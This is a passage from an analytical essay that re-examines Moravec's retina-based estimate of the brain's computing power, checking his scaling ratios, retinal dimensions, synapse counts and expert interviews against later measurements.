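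Sandberg's example of a difference in architecture was RISC versus CISC. A reduced instruction set computer (RISC) has instructions that each do one small thing, while a complex instruction set computer (CISC) has some instructions that combine several steps. To add a pixel to a running total, a RISC machine uses one instruction to fetch the pixel from memory and another to add it. Many CISC machines do both in one instruction. The 7 by 7 filter that adds up every pixel therefore takes 99 instructions on a RISC machine and about 51 on one of these CISC machines, and Moravec's figure of 100 could refer to either.

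Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as "a convenient common notation". For recent machines, he converted scores from benchmark suites, which are collections of test programs, to MIPS. He counted one point on the Spec-92 suite as 1 MIPS, one point on Spec-95 as 40 MIPS and one point on MacBench as 0.66 MIPS. The suites test calculation, memory and other aspects of a computer, so he considered them representative of the performance most programs get. The ratings usually agreed to within a factor of two.

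Benchmark ratings handle differences in architecture well because they depend on how fast a computer finishes a set of programs, not on how many instructions it uses. A RISC machine that needs twice as many instructions for the same work doesn't get a higher rating. But using these ratings means that Moravec's estimate combines two different units. The 100 instructions per detection count steps in a program, while the 1,000 MIPS of a 1998 computer measures its speed relative to other computers. The two match only if the speed of a vision program relative to the test programs is about the same on the new computer as on the one where Moravec learned how much computation vision requires.

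The match can fail badly on unusual hardware, as Moravec described in the same exchange. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a company that built a computer called the CM-2 from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways to fit his robot mapping program onto a machine with 4,096 processors. The program had to line up two grids repeatedly, and the processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for the ordinary workstation on his desk.

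He also said that the CM-2 was very good at calculations that fit its grid. The center-surround operation is one of these, because each point needs data only from its neighbors. A CM-2 might therefore have done the retina's job much better than its 40 MIPS on the mapping program suggest. Carlsmith makes the general point that computing power has several dimensions, including operations per second, memory size, and how fast a machine can move data.

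Sandberg did not think that the problem invalidated the estimate. He wrote that there was no better measure, and that the uncertainty in MIPS matters less when the result is only an order of magnitude. This seems right for ordinary computers. RISC and CISC differ by about a factor of two in the example above, and so do the benchmark suites. Both differences are small compared with the 160-fold difference between two ways of programming the same filter.

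### Vision tasks from 1 to 10,000 MIPS

The vision examples used earlier to illustrate MIPS come from a longer list in which Moravec ranked tasks by the computing speed they needed. The list is also evidence about how much computing machine vision needs. The right-hand column below, which is not Moravec's, gives the number of detections a computer running at the listed speed could make in each image if it processed ten images per second and spent 100 instructions on each detection.

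| Speed in MIPS | What a program could do | Detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | 1,000 |
| 10 | Follow complex gray patches, as in cruise missiles and early self-driving vans | 10,000 |
| 100 | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | 1,000,000 |
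| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | 10,000,000 |

The lower rows fit a figure of about 100 instructions per detection reasonably well. At that rate, a 1-MIPS computer could make a thousand detections in a tenth of a second, which would cover an image of only about 32 by 32 points, but a program that follows a line can predict where the line will be and process only that part of the image. Moravec also recalled that on 1-MIPS computers, "simply scanning" a single image took seconds. At 100 instructions per pixel, an image of 256 by 256 pixels would take 6.6 seconds.

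The row for 1,000 MIPS is the most relevant, because Moravec assigned this speed to the retina. His own mapping program, running at that speed, took in slightly more than one view per second from its stereo cameras. It processed fewer images than the retina but did more with each one, judging distances and building a map, which the retina does not do. Its performance shows that 1,000 MIPS was enough for useful vision, but not whether the same computer could have made a million detections ten times per second.

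For the 10,000-MIPS row, Moravec relied on programs that took "an hour or so" at 10 MIPS to find objects in a bin or build a detailed stereo image. A 10-MIPS computer executes 3.6 × 10^10 instructions in an hour, which would take a 10,000-MIPS computer 3.6 seconds.

The programs also became less efficient as computers became faster. According to Moravec, the best results at 1 MIPS came from hand-crafted programs that extracted what they needed as efficiently as possible. At 100 MIPS, programs compared their input with a wide range of hypotheses and used learning to adjust many of their parameters. The number of instructions used to analyze each point in the image therefore depended on the program's purpose and the computing power available, so Moravec could not take a constant figure from just any successful program.

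In the 1998 exchange, Moravec claimed more directly that a 1,000-MIPS computer processing a million-pixel television image could achieve "similar performance" to the retina's. He was answering a critic, Paul Hughes, who had objected that the estimate ignored the complex structures inside neurons. In that reply, Moravec mentioned no program that had done this and no comparison with recordings from ganglion cells. The claim is still plausible for the edge and motion tests alone, since they need less than 1,000 MIPS by the operation count above.

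Two decades later, Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, said that Moravec's figures for how much computation robot vision requires were likely accurate, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019). He based this opinion on Moravec's expertise in the field, not on a second measurement. He was more wary of comparing the brain's visual processing to deep neural networks, which learn to recognize images through many layers of simple units. These networks seem to need so many layers, perhaps more than the brain has available, that he thought researchers might be missing something about how to build such systems.

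Pearlmutter is also confident only about how much computation robot-vision programs need, and a program can need little because it does less than the retina. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones partly because he was unsure how many FLOP/s it would take to replicate the functions in full.

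## Scaling from retina to brain: neuron count, volume or mass

Moravec's estimate for the brain rose from 10^13 in 1988 to 10^14 in 1998 entirely because he raised the scaling ratio from 10,000 to 100,000.

### From 10,000 to 100,000

In his 2004 memoir, Moravec recalled that he had scaled up by neuron count for *Mind Children* but switched to volume for the later book because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Neuron size matters because a thousand times as many neurons, each taking up 100 times as much space, fill 100,000 times the volume.

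His recollection of the 1998 calculation matches what he published. His recollection of the 1988 one does not fit his own counts. In 1998, Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion:

10^11 / 10^8 = 1,000

Multiplying the retina's 10^9 by 1,000 gives 10^12. To reach 10^13 from neuron counts, Moravec would have needed a ratio of 10,000, and therefore a trillion neurons in the brain. Some estimates were that high, and Merkle allowed for as many in his range of ratios. But Moravec had used 40 billion in 1978, so a trillion in 1988 would have been far from both his earlier and later figures.

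Moravec more likely chose 10,000 as a compromise between the ratio by neuron count, 1,000, and the ratio by volume, 100,000. It is exactly halfway between them in powers of ten. A remark in *Mind Children*, which Carlsmith quotes, also suggests this. Moravec wrote that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average", which would not matter if he were only counting neurons but is a good reason to raise a ratio of 1,000 that seems too low. In *The Universal Robot*, where he repeated the 1988 result, he wrote only that he had reached it "by extrapolation".

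In his notes, Carlsmith dates the ratio of 100,000 to 1988, but the sentence he quotes comes from the 1998 text. If Moravec had multiplied by 100,000 in 1988, *Mind Children* would already have given 10^14.

### The exchange with Sandberg

Moravec defended the use of volume in the peer commentary by Hanson, Sandberg and others. Sandberg had objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in the structure of their tissue, and in the constraints on it, for a comparison of volumes to be meaningful. He preferred to compare neuron counts; by his figures, the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He considered Moravec's ratio of 100,000 a trivial error, since the correct number of neurons appeared later in Moravec's paper.

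Sandberg then drew the wrong conclusion from his own ratio. He wrote that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller ratio gives a smaller total:

10^9 × 1,000 = 10^12 instructions per second

10^9 × 10,000 = 10^13 instructions per second

If neuron count is the right measure, Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec did not mention the slip in his reply. The slip could mislead a reader because it turns an argument for a smaller computer into an argument for a larger one.

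Another calculation in the same comment, a mechanistic estimate, gave a higher figure. Sandberg divided the 30 billion neurons of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into columns of about 100 neurons, each representing one "state". This gives roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 pulses per second, 10^16 pulses cross them every second. At one instruction per pulse, the estimate comes to 10^16 instructions per second, 100 times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting such events is not a useful way to measure computation, because the amount of switching needed for a given result depends heavily on how the system is built.

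Moravec defended volume on evolutionary grounds. Nervous tissue takes materials and energy, and two small neurons take as much as one neuron twice as large. Evolution can produce either, so it should favor whichever arrangement computes more in the same space, and the number of neurons will vary between structures according to what works best in each. Moravec considered mass an equally good measure because tissue is mostly water, so a brain of 1,500 cubic centimeters weighs about 1,500 grams.

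Moravec added that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Those 50 neurons would have only 2,500 synapses in total, so he was evidently illustrating how far off a neuron count could be, not proposing to count synapses instead.

The argument works well against neuron count, since there is no reason to expect a small cell with a few connections to do as much as a large one with thousands. But it gives less support to volume than Moravec needed. Even if evolution has made both the retina and the cortex compute as much as possible in the space they occupy, that maximum could differ between them because they do different jobs under different conditions. To multiply by volume, Moravec had to assume that the maximum amount of computing per cubic centimeter is about the same in both tissues.

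### A test inside the brain

The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, shows how much the choice of measure matters. According to Carlsmith, it contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 percent of the brain's total, but weighs only about 154 grams, or 10 percent of the brain's mass.

Scaling by neuron count gives every neuron in the brain the same ten instructions per second that Moravec's estimate implies for a neuron in the retina. For scaling by mass, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* supplies a rate of 50,000 MIPS per gram of tissue. The two methods divide the brain's computing very differently (the last two columns are in instructions per second):

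| Part of the brain | Neurons | Mass | Scaled by neuron count | Scaled by mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 154 g | 6.9 × 10^11 | 7.7 × 10^12 |
| Everything else | 17 billion | 1,346 g | 1.7 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^13 |
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 1,500 g | 8.6 × 10^11 | 7.5 × 10^13 |

By neuron count, the cerebellum does four-fifths of the brain's computing. By mass, it does a tenth.

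Two facts in Carlsmith's review favor scaling by mass rather than neuron count. Most of the cerebellum's neurons, about 50 billion, are granule cells, which have relatively few synapses each. The cerebellum also uses less than 10 percent of the brain's energy, which is close to its share of the mass but far below its share of the neurons.

Medical cases support the same conclusion, though less firmly. A very small number of people have no cerebellum. Carlsmith cites reports that some of them have only mildly affected intelligence, if it is affected at all, although others have severe cognitive impairments and many have trouble controlling their movements. Other researchers dispute the reports of people with no symptoms. If every neuron did the same amount of computing, all of these people would lack about 80 percent of a normal brain's computing power. That is hard to reconcile with the milder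 cases, unless the tasks doctors tested need very little computing power.

Carlsmith raised these cases for a different purpose, to ask whether an estimate of the brain's computing power could leave out the cerebellum. He decided to include it because some human skills probably depend on it.

### How large the retina is

If volume or mass is the better measure, the estimate depends on the retina's size, which Moravec described in several ways. In 1998, Moravec wrote that the retina is less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick. A full square centimeter at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimeters:

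1,500 / 0.05 = 30,000

This ratio is well below the 100,000 that Moravec used in the same text. The retina would have to be only about 5.5 millimeters on a side to give a ratio that high.

A year later he gave a larger retina but counted only part of it. In his magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec put the retina at about two centimeters across and half a millimeter thick. He explained that most of this thickness consists of light-sensing cells, and that the circuitry that processes the image takes up only a tenth of a millimeter. He gave the weight of this circuitry as 0.02 grams and the brain as 75,000 times heavier. The total can be worked out per gram:

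1,000 MIPS / 0.02 g = 50,000 MIPS per gram

50,000 MIPS per gram × 1,500 g = 75 million MIPS, or 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second

Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS. Carlsmith takes the 0.02 grams from a 2008 article and treats it as the weight of the retina, but in 1999 the figure clearly referred to the processing circuitry alone.

Even the circuitry should weigh more than this, given Moravec's own dimensions. A flat disc two centimeters across and a tenth of a millimeter thick has a volume of 0.031 cubic centimeters and weighs about 0.03 grams, which makes the brain-to-retina ratio 48,000. If the disc includes the light-sensing cells and is half a millimeter thick, its volume is 0.157 cubic centimeters. The ratio is then about 9,600, and the total for the brain is again the 10^13 given in *Mind Children*.

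In a 2010 book that Carlsmith cites, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina weighs 0.4 grams, based on an area of 2,500 square millimeters and an average thickness of 0.16 millimeters, which give a volume of 0.4 cubic centimeters. At that weight, the retina's 1,000 MIPS works out to 2,500 MIPS per gram, so a 1,500-gram brain needs 3.75 million MIPS, or about 4 × 10^12 instructions per second. Sarpeshkar's weight is 20 times the one Moravec used for the retina's circuitry, so using it lowers the brain's total by a factor of 20.

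Measurements of the eye show that neither man had the right area for the retina. Lucente, Taloni and colleagues (2023), in *Widefield and Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging*, worked out how much of the retina a camera can photograph. They treated the eye as a sphere 24 millimeters in diameter, with a surface of 1,808 square millimeters. The front of the eye takes up about a third of this, and the retina lines the remaining 1,219 square millimeters. When they combined six photographs of a real eye, the camera's software measured 1,406 square millimeters. They also cite a magnetic resonance imaging study of 73 eyes by Nagra and colleagues, which found an average of 1,363 square millimeters, give or take 160. Lucente and colleagues think their geometrical figure is lower mainly because a real eye is not a perfect sphere.

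Sarpeshkar's retina is therefore larger than the entire surface of the eyeball. Moravec's disc, at 314 square millimeters, has less than a quarter of the measured area, and his 1998 square has less than a tenth. A flat disc is a poor model because the retina lines more than half of a sphere and measures about 51 millimeters from edge to edge along the curve.

The average thickness is less certain, though *Assessment of inner and outer retinal layer metrics* provides a partial check. In normal eyes, the layers that contain the light-sensing cells had an average volume of 4.08 cubic millimeters within the scanned area. Scanners of this kind usually cover a square six millimeters on a side, which would make these layers about 0.11 millimeters thick. Moravec's dimensions leave 0.4 millimeters for them, so his figure of half a millimeter for the whole retina is probably too high. Sarpeshkar's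 average of 0.16 millimeters is more plausible, especially as the scan covers only the central part of the retina.

The table compares these versions of the retina. All of them use 1,500 cubic centimeters for the brain's volume and 10^9 instructions per second for the retina's work.

| Retina | Area (mm²) | Thickness (mm) | Volume (cm³) | Scaling ratio | Brain (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
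| Moravec, 1998 dimensions | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30,000 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1999 dimensions, circuitry only | 314 | 0.1 | 0.031 | 48,000 | 4.8 × 10^13 |
| Moravec, 0.02 grams of circuitry | not given | 0.1 | 0.02 | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2,500 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 3,750 | 3.8 × 10^12 |
| Measured area, Sarpeshkar's thickness | 1,363 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 6,900 | 6.9 × 10^12 |
| Measured area, Moravec's thickness for the circuitry | 1,363 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 11,000 | 1.1 × 10^13 |

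With the measured area, Moravec's preferred method gives about 10^13 instructions per second, the figure he had abandoned. Differences between eyes hardly affect this, because the spread of 160 square millimeters changes the area by only 12 percent. The thickness of the circuitry could matter more. If it averaged 0.05 millimeters instead of 0.1, the brain's total would be 2.2 × 10^13. But for the circuitry to weigh only 0.02 grams, it would have to average 0.015 millimeters thick, about the width of one cell body. It cannot be that thin, because it contains two layers of cells and two zones of synapses.

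The same correction applies to every animal that Moravec rated by brain weight. He rated a rat, with about a gram of neural tissue, at 50,000 MIPS. If the retina's circuitry weighs 0.14 grams, a gram of tissue provides only about 7,000 MIPS.

Moravec had good reason to leave out the light-sensing cells, because a robot's camera does their job and the 100 instructions per detection cover only the later processing of the image. But he did not make a similar deduction from the brain. Its 1,500 grams include white matter, the bundles of long fibers that connect one region with another, and his method assumes that a gram of these fibers does as much computing as a gram of the retina's circuitry. If white matter made up half of the brain and did no computing, the ratio would fall from 11,000 to 5,500.

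### Recounting the neurons

Estimates of the brain's neuron count have also changed since 1998, though less than estimates of the retina's size. If the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons are 80 percent of the total, the brain has about 86 billion, slightly fewer than Moravec's 100 billion. Carlsmith considers Sandberg's upper figure of 10^12 too large, which leaves only the low end of Sandberg's range.

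*Human photoreceptor cone density measured with adaptive optics technology* reports that the retina has an average of 92 million rods and 4.6 million cones. Together these nearly equal Moravec's figure of 100 million neurons for the retina. By Carlsmith's figures, the retina also has tens of millions of other neurons. If it has 20 to 50 million of these, its total is roughly 117 to 147 million neurons, and the brain has 590 to 740 times as many.

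This count includes the light-sensing cells, but Moravec's weight of 0.02 grams does not. A fair comparison between neuron count and volume must either include these cells in both or exclude them from both. Without them, the retina has only 20 to 50 million neurons, and the brain has 1,700 to 4,300 times as many.

| | Ratio by volume | Ratio by neuron count |
|---|---|---|
| With the light-sensing cells | 6,900 | 590 to 740 |
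| Without them | 11,000 | 1,700 to 4,300 |

In 1998, Moravec's brain-to-retina ratio was 100 times as large by volume as by neuron count. Using the retina's measured area and treating the light-sensing cells consistently reduces this difference to a factor of between 3 and 12. Most of his dispute with Sandberg therefore came from an underestimate of the retina's size, rather than from the question of principle they argued about.

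Moravec preferred to scale by volume because brain neurons are larger than retinal neurons. His 1998 ratios imply that the average brain neuron, with its share of the surrounding tissue, takes up 100 times as much space as the average retinal neuron. The measured area and Sarpeshkar's thickness give a ratio of about ten, which supports his claim that brain neurons are larger but is much less than his estimate requires.

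A count between the table's two rows may also be reasonable. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist who models the retina, suggested to Carlsmith that for vision in bright light it might make more sense to count only the roughly five million cones instead of all the light-sensing cells. Adding these to the 20 to 50 million other retinal neurons gives a brain-to-retina neuron ratio between 1,600 and 3,400. Scaling Moravec's estimate for edge and motion detection by this ratio gives between 1.6 × 10^12 and 3.4 × 10^12 instructions per second for the whole brain.

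### Synapses and energy

Carlsmith collected five possible ratios, including one based on synapses and one based on the energy that each tissue uses. Applied to Moravec's 10^9, they give:

| Measure | Scaling ratio | Brain (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
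| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

The estimate can therefore range from 10^12 to 10^15 depending on the choice of ratio alone. Among the ratios based on mass and volume, Moravec's is the highest and the one using Sarpeshkar's 0.4-gram retina is the lowest. The ratios based on the measured area, 6,900 and 11,000, are closer to the lowest.

The number of synapses is the only measure that supports a ratio of 100,000 or more without understating the size of the retina. Carlsmith puts the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and uses Sarpeshkar's figure of about 10^9 for the retina. In 1998, Moravec gave the brain 100 trillion synapses when he estimated its memory, and dividing that by 10^9 gives 100,000. His example of the neuron with 10,000 synapses suggests that he thought connections mattered. He could have defended his ratio this way, but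 he did not use synapses to scale up from the retina.

Synapse counts also explain how a brain neuron could do much more than a retinal one. By these counts, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and the retina has about ten, so the average brain neuron has at least 100 times as many. Moravec's estimate gives it 100 times as many instructions per second as the average retinal neuron.

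The count of a billion synapses for the retina is poorly supported, however, and Carlsmith was not sure where Sarpeshkar had got it. If each of a million ganglion cells receives 10 to 100 excitatory synapses from bipolar cells, those connections account for only 10^7 to 10^8 synapses. Nearly all of the billion would then have to be elsewhere in the retina, at an average of several per neuron. This is possible, but it doesn't confirm the count. If the retina had ten billion synapses, the brain-to-retina ratio would be ten times lower.

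Another difficulty is that synapses in the retina are probably busier. Carlsmith's review notes that some neurons in early sensory systems release their chemical signals continuously, in amounts that vary with the cell's voltage, instead of waiting for a pulse. In the brain as a whole, the average synapse receives a pulse only once every one to ten seconds. Carlsmith reports that Sarpeshkar assumed 12 computations per second at each synapse in the retina. On that assumption, the two tissues can be compared by their synaptic activity:

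Retina: 10^9 synapses × 12 per second = 1.2 × 10^10 per second

Brain: 10^13 to 10^15 pulses received per second

The brain's activity is between 800 and 80,000 times the retina's, which gives a total of 8 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^13 instructions per second, all below 10^14. The synapse ratio supports Moravec's figure only if a synapse requires the same amount of computing however often it is used. That could be true of a program that updates every connection at every step, but a program that computes only when a pulse arrives would need much less computing for the brain's quieter synapses.

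The energy ratio of about 4,000 depends on the same retinal weight as the ratio by mass, so it is not separate evidence. Sarpeshkar multiplied 0.2 grams of rods, half the weight of his 0.4-gram retina, by the energy that a gram of this tissue uses in the dark, and got 2.1 milliwatts for the rods. A retina with the measured area would weigh about 0.22 grams and use correspondingly less energy, which would raise both ratios to about 7,000.

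The energy figures are more useful for checking Moravec's argument about evolution, which assumes that a gram of retina uses about as much energy as a gram of brain. With Sarpeshkar's figures for the retina, the brain uses about 4,000 times as much energy as the retina and has 3,750 times its mass. A gram of each tissue therefore uses nearly the same amount of energy, at least when the eye is in the dark.

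## Whether the retina is a fair sample of the brain

Moravec's remaining premise is that a gram of brain needs, on average, as much computation as a gram of retina. To state it exactly, let k be the number of instructions per second that a program needs to do the job of an average gram of brain, divided by the number it needs for a gram of retina. Then:

brain = 10^9 × scaling ratio × k

Moravec left k out, which is the same as setting it to 1. His total would be five times too low if k were 5, and five times too high if it were 0.2. Only the average matters, so his estimate could still be right if some parts of the brain need far more computation than the retina, as long as others need less.

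The retina differs from the rest of the brain in many ways, but a difference biases the estimate only if it changes k. Carlsmith pointed out that several of the differences he listed don't clearly imply that the brain needs more computation per unit. For example, researchers have catalogued far more of the retina's cell types than of the brain's. That makes k harder to know, but it isn't a reason to think k is above or below 1.

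The value of k also depends on the unit used for scaling. If an average brain neuron has 50 times as many synapses as a retinal neuron and does 50 times as much computation, k is 50 when scaling by neurons and 1 when scaling by synapses.

### Learning

The retina probably learns less than other circuits do. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister said that researchers had looked for sophisticated forms of learning in the retina, such as image storage, and had not found them. The retina adjusts to its recent input over periods from tenths of a second to a day, but the brain stores skills and memories for years. A program that does the same must use computation to update its stored connections, which pushes k above 1.

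Carlsmith collected figures for how much computation learning might require. Under a Hebbian rule, which changes a connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, each update takes perhaps three to five operations. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, runs through the network once forward and once backward, so it roughly doubles the computation. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several interacting variables so that new memories do not erase old ones. Carlsmith estimated, very uncertainly, that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a network with one variable per synapse.

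Energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning adds. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than half of the energy used in the neocortex, the larger part of the cortex, goes to ordinary signaling. If computation is proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the estimate for signaling alone. But nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and it may not resemble any of those considered here.

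Chichilnisky thought the difference between the retina and the brain was probably a matter of degree. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020), he argued that plasticity, the capacity of a circuit to change with experience, takes a lot of resources to build and makes malfunctions more likely. Plasticity should therefore have evolved only where its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. If half of the brain's tissue learned, and learning doubled the computation there, k would rise only to 1.5.

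### One-way signal flow

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020), Baccus thought "the trickiest difference" might be recurrence, in which signals return to neurons that helped produce them. The retina has local loops, such as horizontal cells inhibiting the photoreceptors that excite them, but Baccus said a model of the retina in which signals only move forward still does well. In the cortex, whole regions send signals back to the regions that supply them.

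A feedback loop does not by itself require more computation. If region A sends 1,000 connections to region B and B sends 1,000 back, a program has 2,000 connections to compute, the same as if all of them ran from A to B. Baccus was concerned about timing, because feedback might produce oscillations in which a difference of one millisecond matters, and his models average a neuron's firing over ten milliseconds.

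A program that recomputes every connection at every step would then need ten times as many steps, but one that computes only when a pulse arrives would do no extra work, because it would just record each pulse's arrival time more precisely. Baccus himself expected that a model could track timing without simulating the biology in detail.

The evidence that such timing matters is mixed. Meister recalls that several prominent articles in the 1990s reported synchronized oscillations in the visual cortex of cats and proposed that they link the parts of a moving object. Later researchers traced these oscillations back to the retina and found they were a side effect of anesthesia. But Carlsmith cites neurons in the owl's auditory system that respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Recurrence could therefore raise k in some regions, but we have little basis for estimating k for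 the whole brain.

### Connections per neuron

Baccus also noted that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs. For comparison, Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, mapped a block of human retina measuring 180 by 180 by 150 micrometers from near the center of one donor's fovea. They identified 3,008 cells, of which 602 were glia (non-neuronal cells). Their software found about 368,000 synapses, or about 150 for each of the 2,400 neurons.

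*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives figures of 92,000 neurons and nearly a billion synapses per cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. The right-hand column below gives averages for the human brain, calculated from 86 billion neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in 1,500 cubic centimeters.

| | Human fovea | Mouse cortex | Human brain, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons per mm³ | 500,000 | 92,000 | 57,000 |
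| Synapses per mm³ | 76 million | 1 billion | 67 to 670 million |
| Synapses per neuron | 150 | 11,000 | 1,200 to 12,000 |

An average brain neuron has 8 to 80 times as many synapses as a neuron in the fovea. But a cubic millimeter of brain has only 0.9 to 9 times as many synapses as a cubic millimeter of fovea, because the brain's neurons are more spread out. The brain's higher connectivity is therefore a serious objection to scaling by neuron count, but a much weaker one to scaling by volume. If computation depends on the number of synapses, k is between about 1 and 9 for Moravec's method.

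It could also be well below 1, because retinal synapses are probably busier than typical brain synapses. Sarpeshkar assumed that each retinal synapse performs 12 computations per second, which gives 9 × 10^8 per second for a cubic millimeter of fovea. The brain's 10^13 to 10^15 pulses per second average between 7 × 10^6 and 7 × 10^8 per cubic millimeter. Carlsmith notes that in 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler similarly assumed that a typical volume of brain is less active than the same volume of retina responding to light.

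These comparisons are rough because the software that counted the synapses reported some that do not exist, particularly among those made by amacrine cells, and because the fovea is the most tightly packed part of the retina. The block held 599 ganglion cells beneath 0.027 square millimeters of retinal surface, or 22,000 per square millimeter. A million ganglion cells spread over the whole retina average about 730 per square millimeter.

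Moravec's method assigns 1,000 instructions per second to every ganglion cell, which implies that a square millimeter of fovea does 30 times as much computing as an average square millimeter of retina. The true difference is probably smaller, since a ganglion cell in the fovea receives signals from very few photoreceptors and may need fewer instructions. Still, if computing per unit of tissue can vary this much within the retina, it could easily differ several-fold between the retina and the cortex.

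The fovea also provides a check on the poorly supported figure of a billion synapses for the whole retina, which falls between two estimates scaled up from the foveal block. The block has about 610 synapses per ganglion cell, which would give 6 × 10^8 for a million ganglion cells. This is probably too low, because ganglion cells outside the fovea collect signals from many more neurons. Scaling the block up by area gives 1.9 × 10^10, which is too high because most of the retina is less crowded.

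### A thin, transparent sheet

Sandberg objected to using the retina as a sample of the brain in the 1998 peer commentary by Hanson and others. He wrote that the retina has to be two-dimensional to function, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network, which he thought could have significantly more computing power. He concluded that using the retina to estimate the brain's computing power was "very uncertain".

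The cortex's extra dimension puts more tissue within reach of each neuron. In a sheet 0.18 millimeters thick, like the block from the fovea, the tissue within half a millimeter of a neuron has a volume of about 0.14 cubic millimeters. In solid tissue it is 0.52 cubic millimeters, almost four times as much. But neurons are more than five times as dense in the fovea as in the mouse cortex, so a foveal neuron has about 70,000 others within that distance and a cortical neuron only about 48,000. Farther from the fovea, where cells are sparser, the cortex would have the advantage. Any advantage should also appear as more synapses per cubic millimeter, which the range of 1 to 9 for k already includes.

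Moravec conceded that the retina is not typical of the brain, and said he would use some other structure if he had convincing computational equivalents for one. He thought his estimate for the brain could be too high or too low. Evolution may have refined the retina more than the average neural structure, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through. The retina would then do an unusual amount of computing for its size, and the estimate would be too high. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, so evolution may have had more freedom to find better circuits there, in which case the estimate would be too low.

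Moravec did not say how large either effect might be. Both could be real, and they would not necessarily cancel out. The retina and the brain use similar amounts of energy per gram, which is mild evidence against a very large difference in either direction, but one tissue could use that energy more efficiently than the other.

### One specialized task

Sandberg also described the retina as highly optimized and "fairly stereotypal", meaning that it repeats much the same circuit across its surface. This could bias the estimate because a program can exploit the repetition. According to Meister, each type of ganglion cell follows the same rules at every point on the retina, to a first approximation. A program can therefore use one short routine everywhere and share partial results between neighboring points. Running sums, for instance, reduce the 7 by 7 filter from 99 operations per pixel to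 12. If circuits elsewhere in the brain are less regular, a program that replaces them cannot save as much computation.

This problem largely doesn't affect Moravec's figure, because the filter needs about 100 instructions per detection without any sharing. Irregular circuits would mainly require more memory, since the program would have to store separate connection strengths for each neuron instead of one set for each type.

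The retina is repetitive but not simple. In *Eyewire II*, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues (2026) call the simplicity of its basic plan "deceptive", because most mammals have around 130 types of retinal neuron. Chichilnisky saw no reason to expect some neurons in the brain or retina to be radically simple and others radically complicated.

Individual cortical neurons may still be more complicated than retinal neurons. Meister said that some cortical neurons, the pyramidal cells, behave like two simple neurons joined together, which doubles the computation. Baccus recalled another estimate of about five computing units per cell. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas gave Carlsmith a possible range of 10 to 100,000 times the computation of a neuron that only adds up its inputs.

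A factor of two or five would not undermine Moravec's estimate, because scaling by volume already allows more computation for larger neurons. Based on the retina's measured area, the average brain neuron takes up about ten times as much space as the average retinal neuron, so it is allotted about ten times as many instructions. The estimate would be badly wrong only if the factor were in the upper part of Jonas's range and retinal neurons lacked similar complexity. Some retinal neurons do have it. Starburst amacrine cells, which help detect the direction of motion, appear to compute separately in each branch.

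### What three retina researchers told Carlsmith

Meister was the most favorable of the three to scaling up from the retina. He would use this method to set an upper limit on the difficulty of simulating the brain. He thought that human-level AI would probably need less computation than that limit, because the brain may solve problems inefficiently. Synapses are noisy, for example, so the brain uses large numbers of neurons to represent one variable, while a computer can store the variable once.

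Meister also pointed out that people produce little information. Typing, speaking and playing the piano each produce between 10 and 40 bits per second. He acknowledged that a short answer can take a great deal of computing, as when finding the prime factors of a large number, but he saw no positive evidence that human tasks are like that.

Redundancy can reduce the total only so far. In his 2025 article on the retina, Meister rejects the idea that large populations of neurons generally represent just a few variables. He finds it implausible that the prefrontal cortex would use a billion neurons to represent three variables.

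Meister's upper limit also differs from Moravec's 10^14. Meister had not done the calculation, and he had in mind a model that reproduces the retina's signals and would allow it at most one simple model neuron per cell. At the 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron used earlier, 86 billion neurons would need about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's total.

When Carlsmith asked whether neurons in the cortex need about as much computation as neurons in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe." He thought that a comparison by volume might work, and that the cortex probably performs many computations similar to the retina's, such as adjusting to changes in its input and removing redundant information. He added that researchers had often attributed a computation to the cortex and later discovered that it happens first in the retina.

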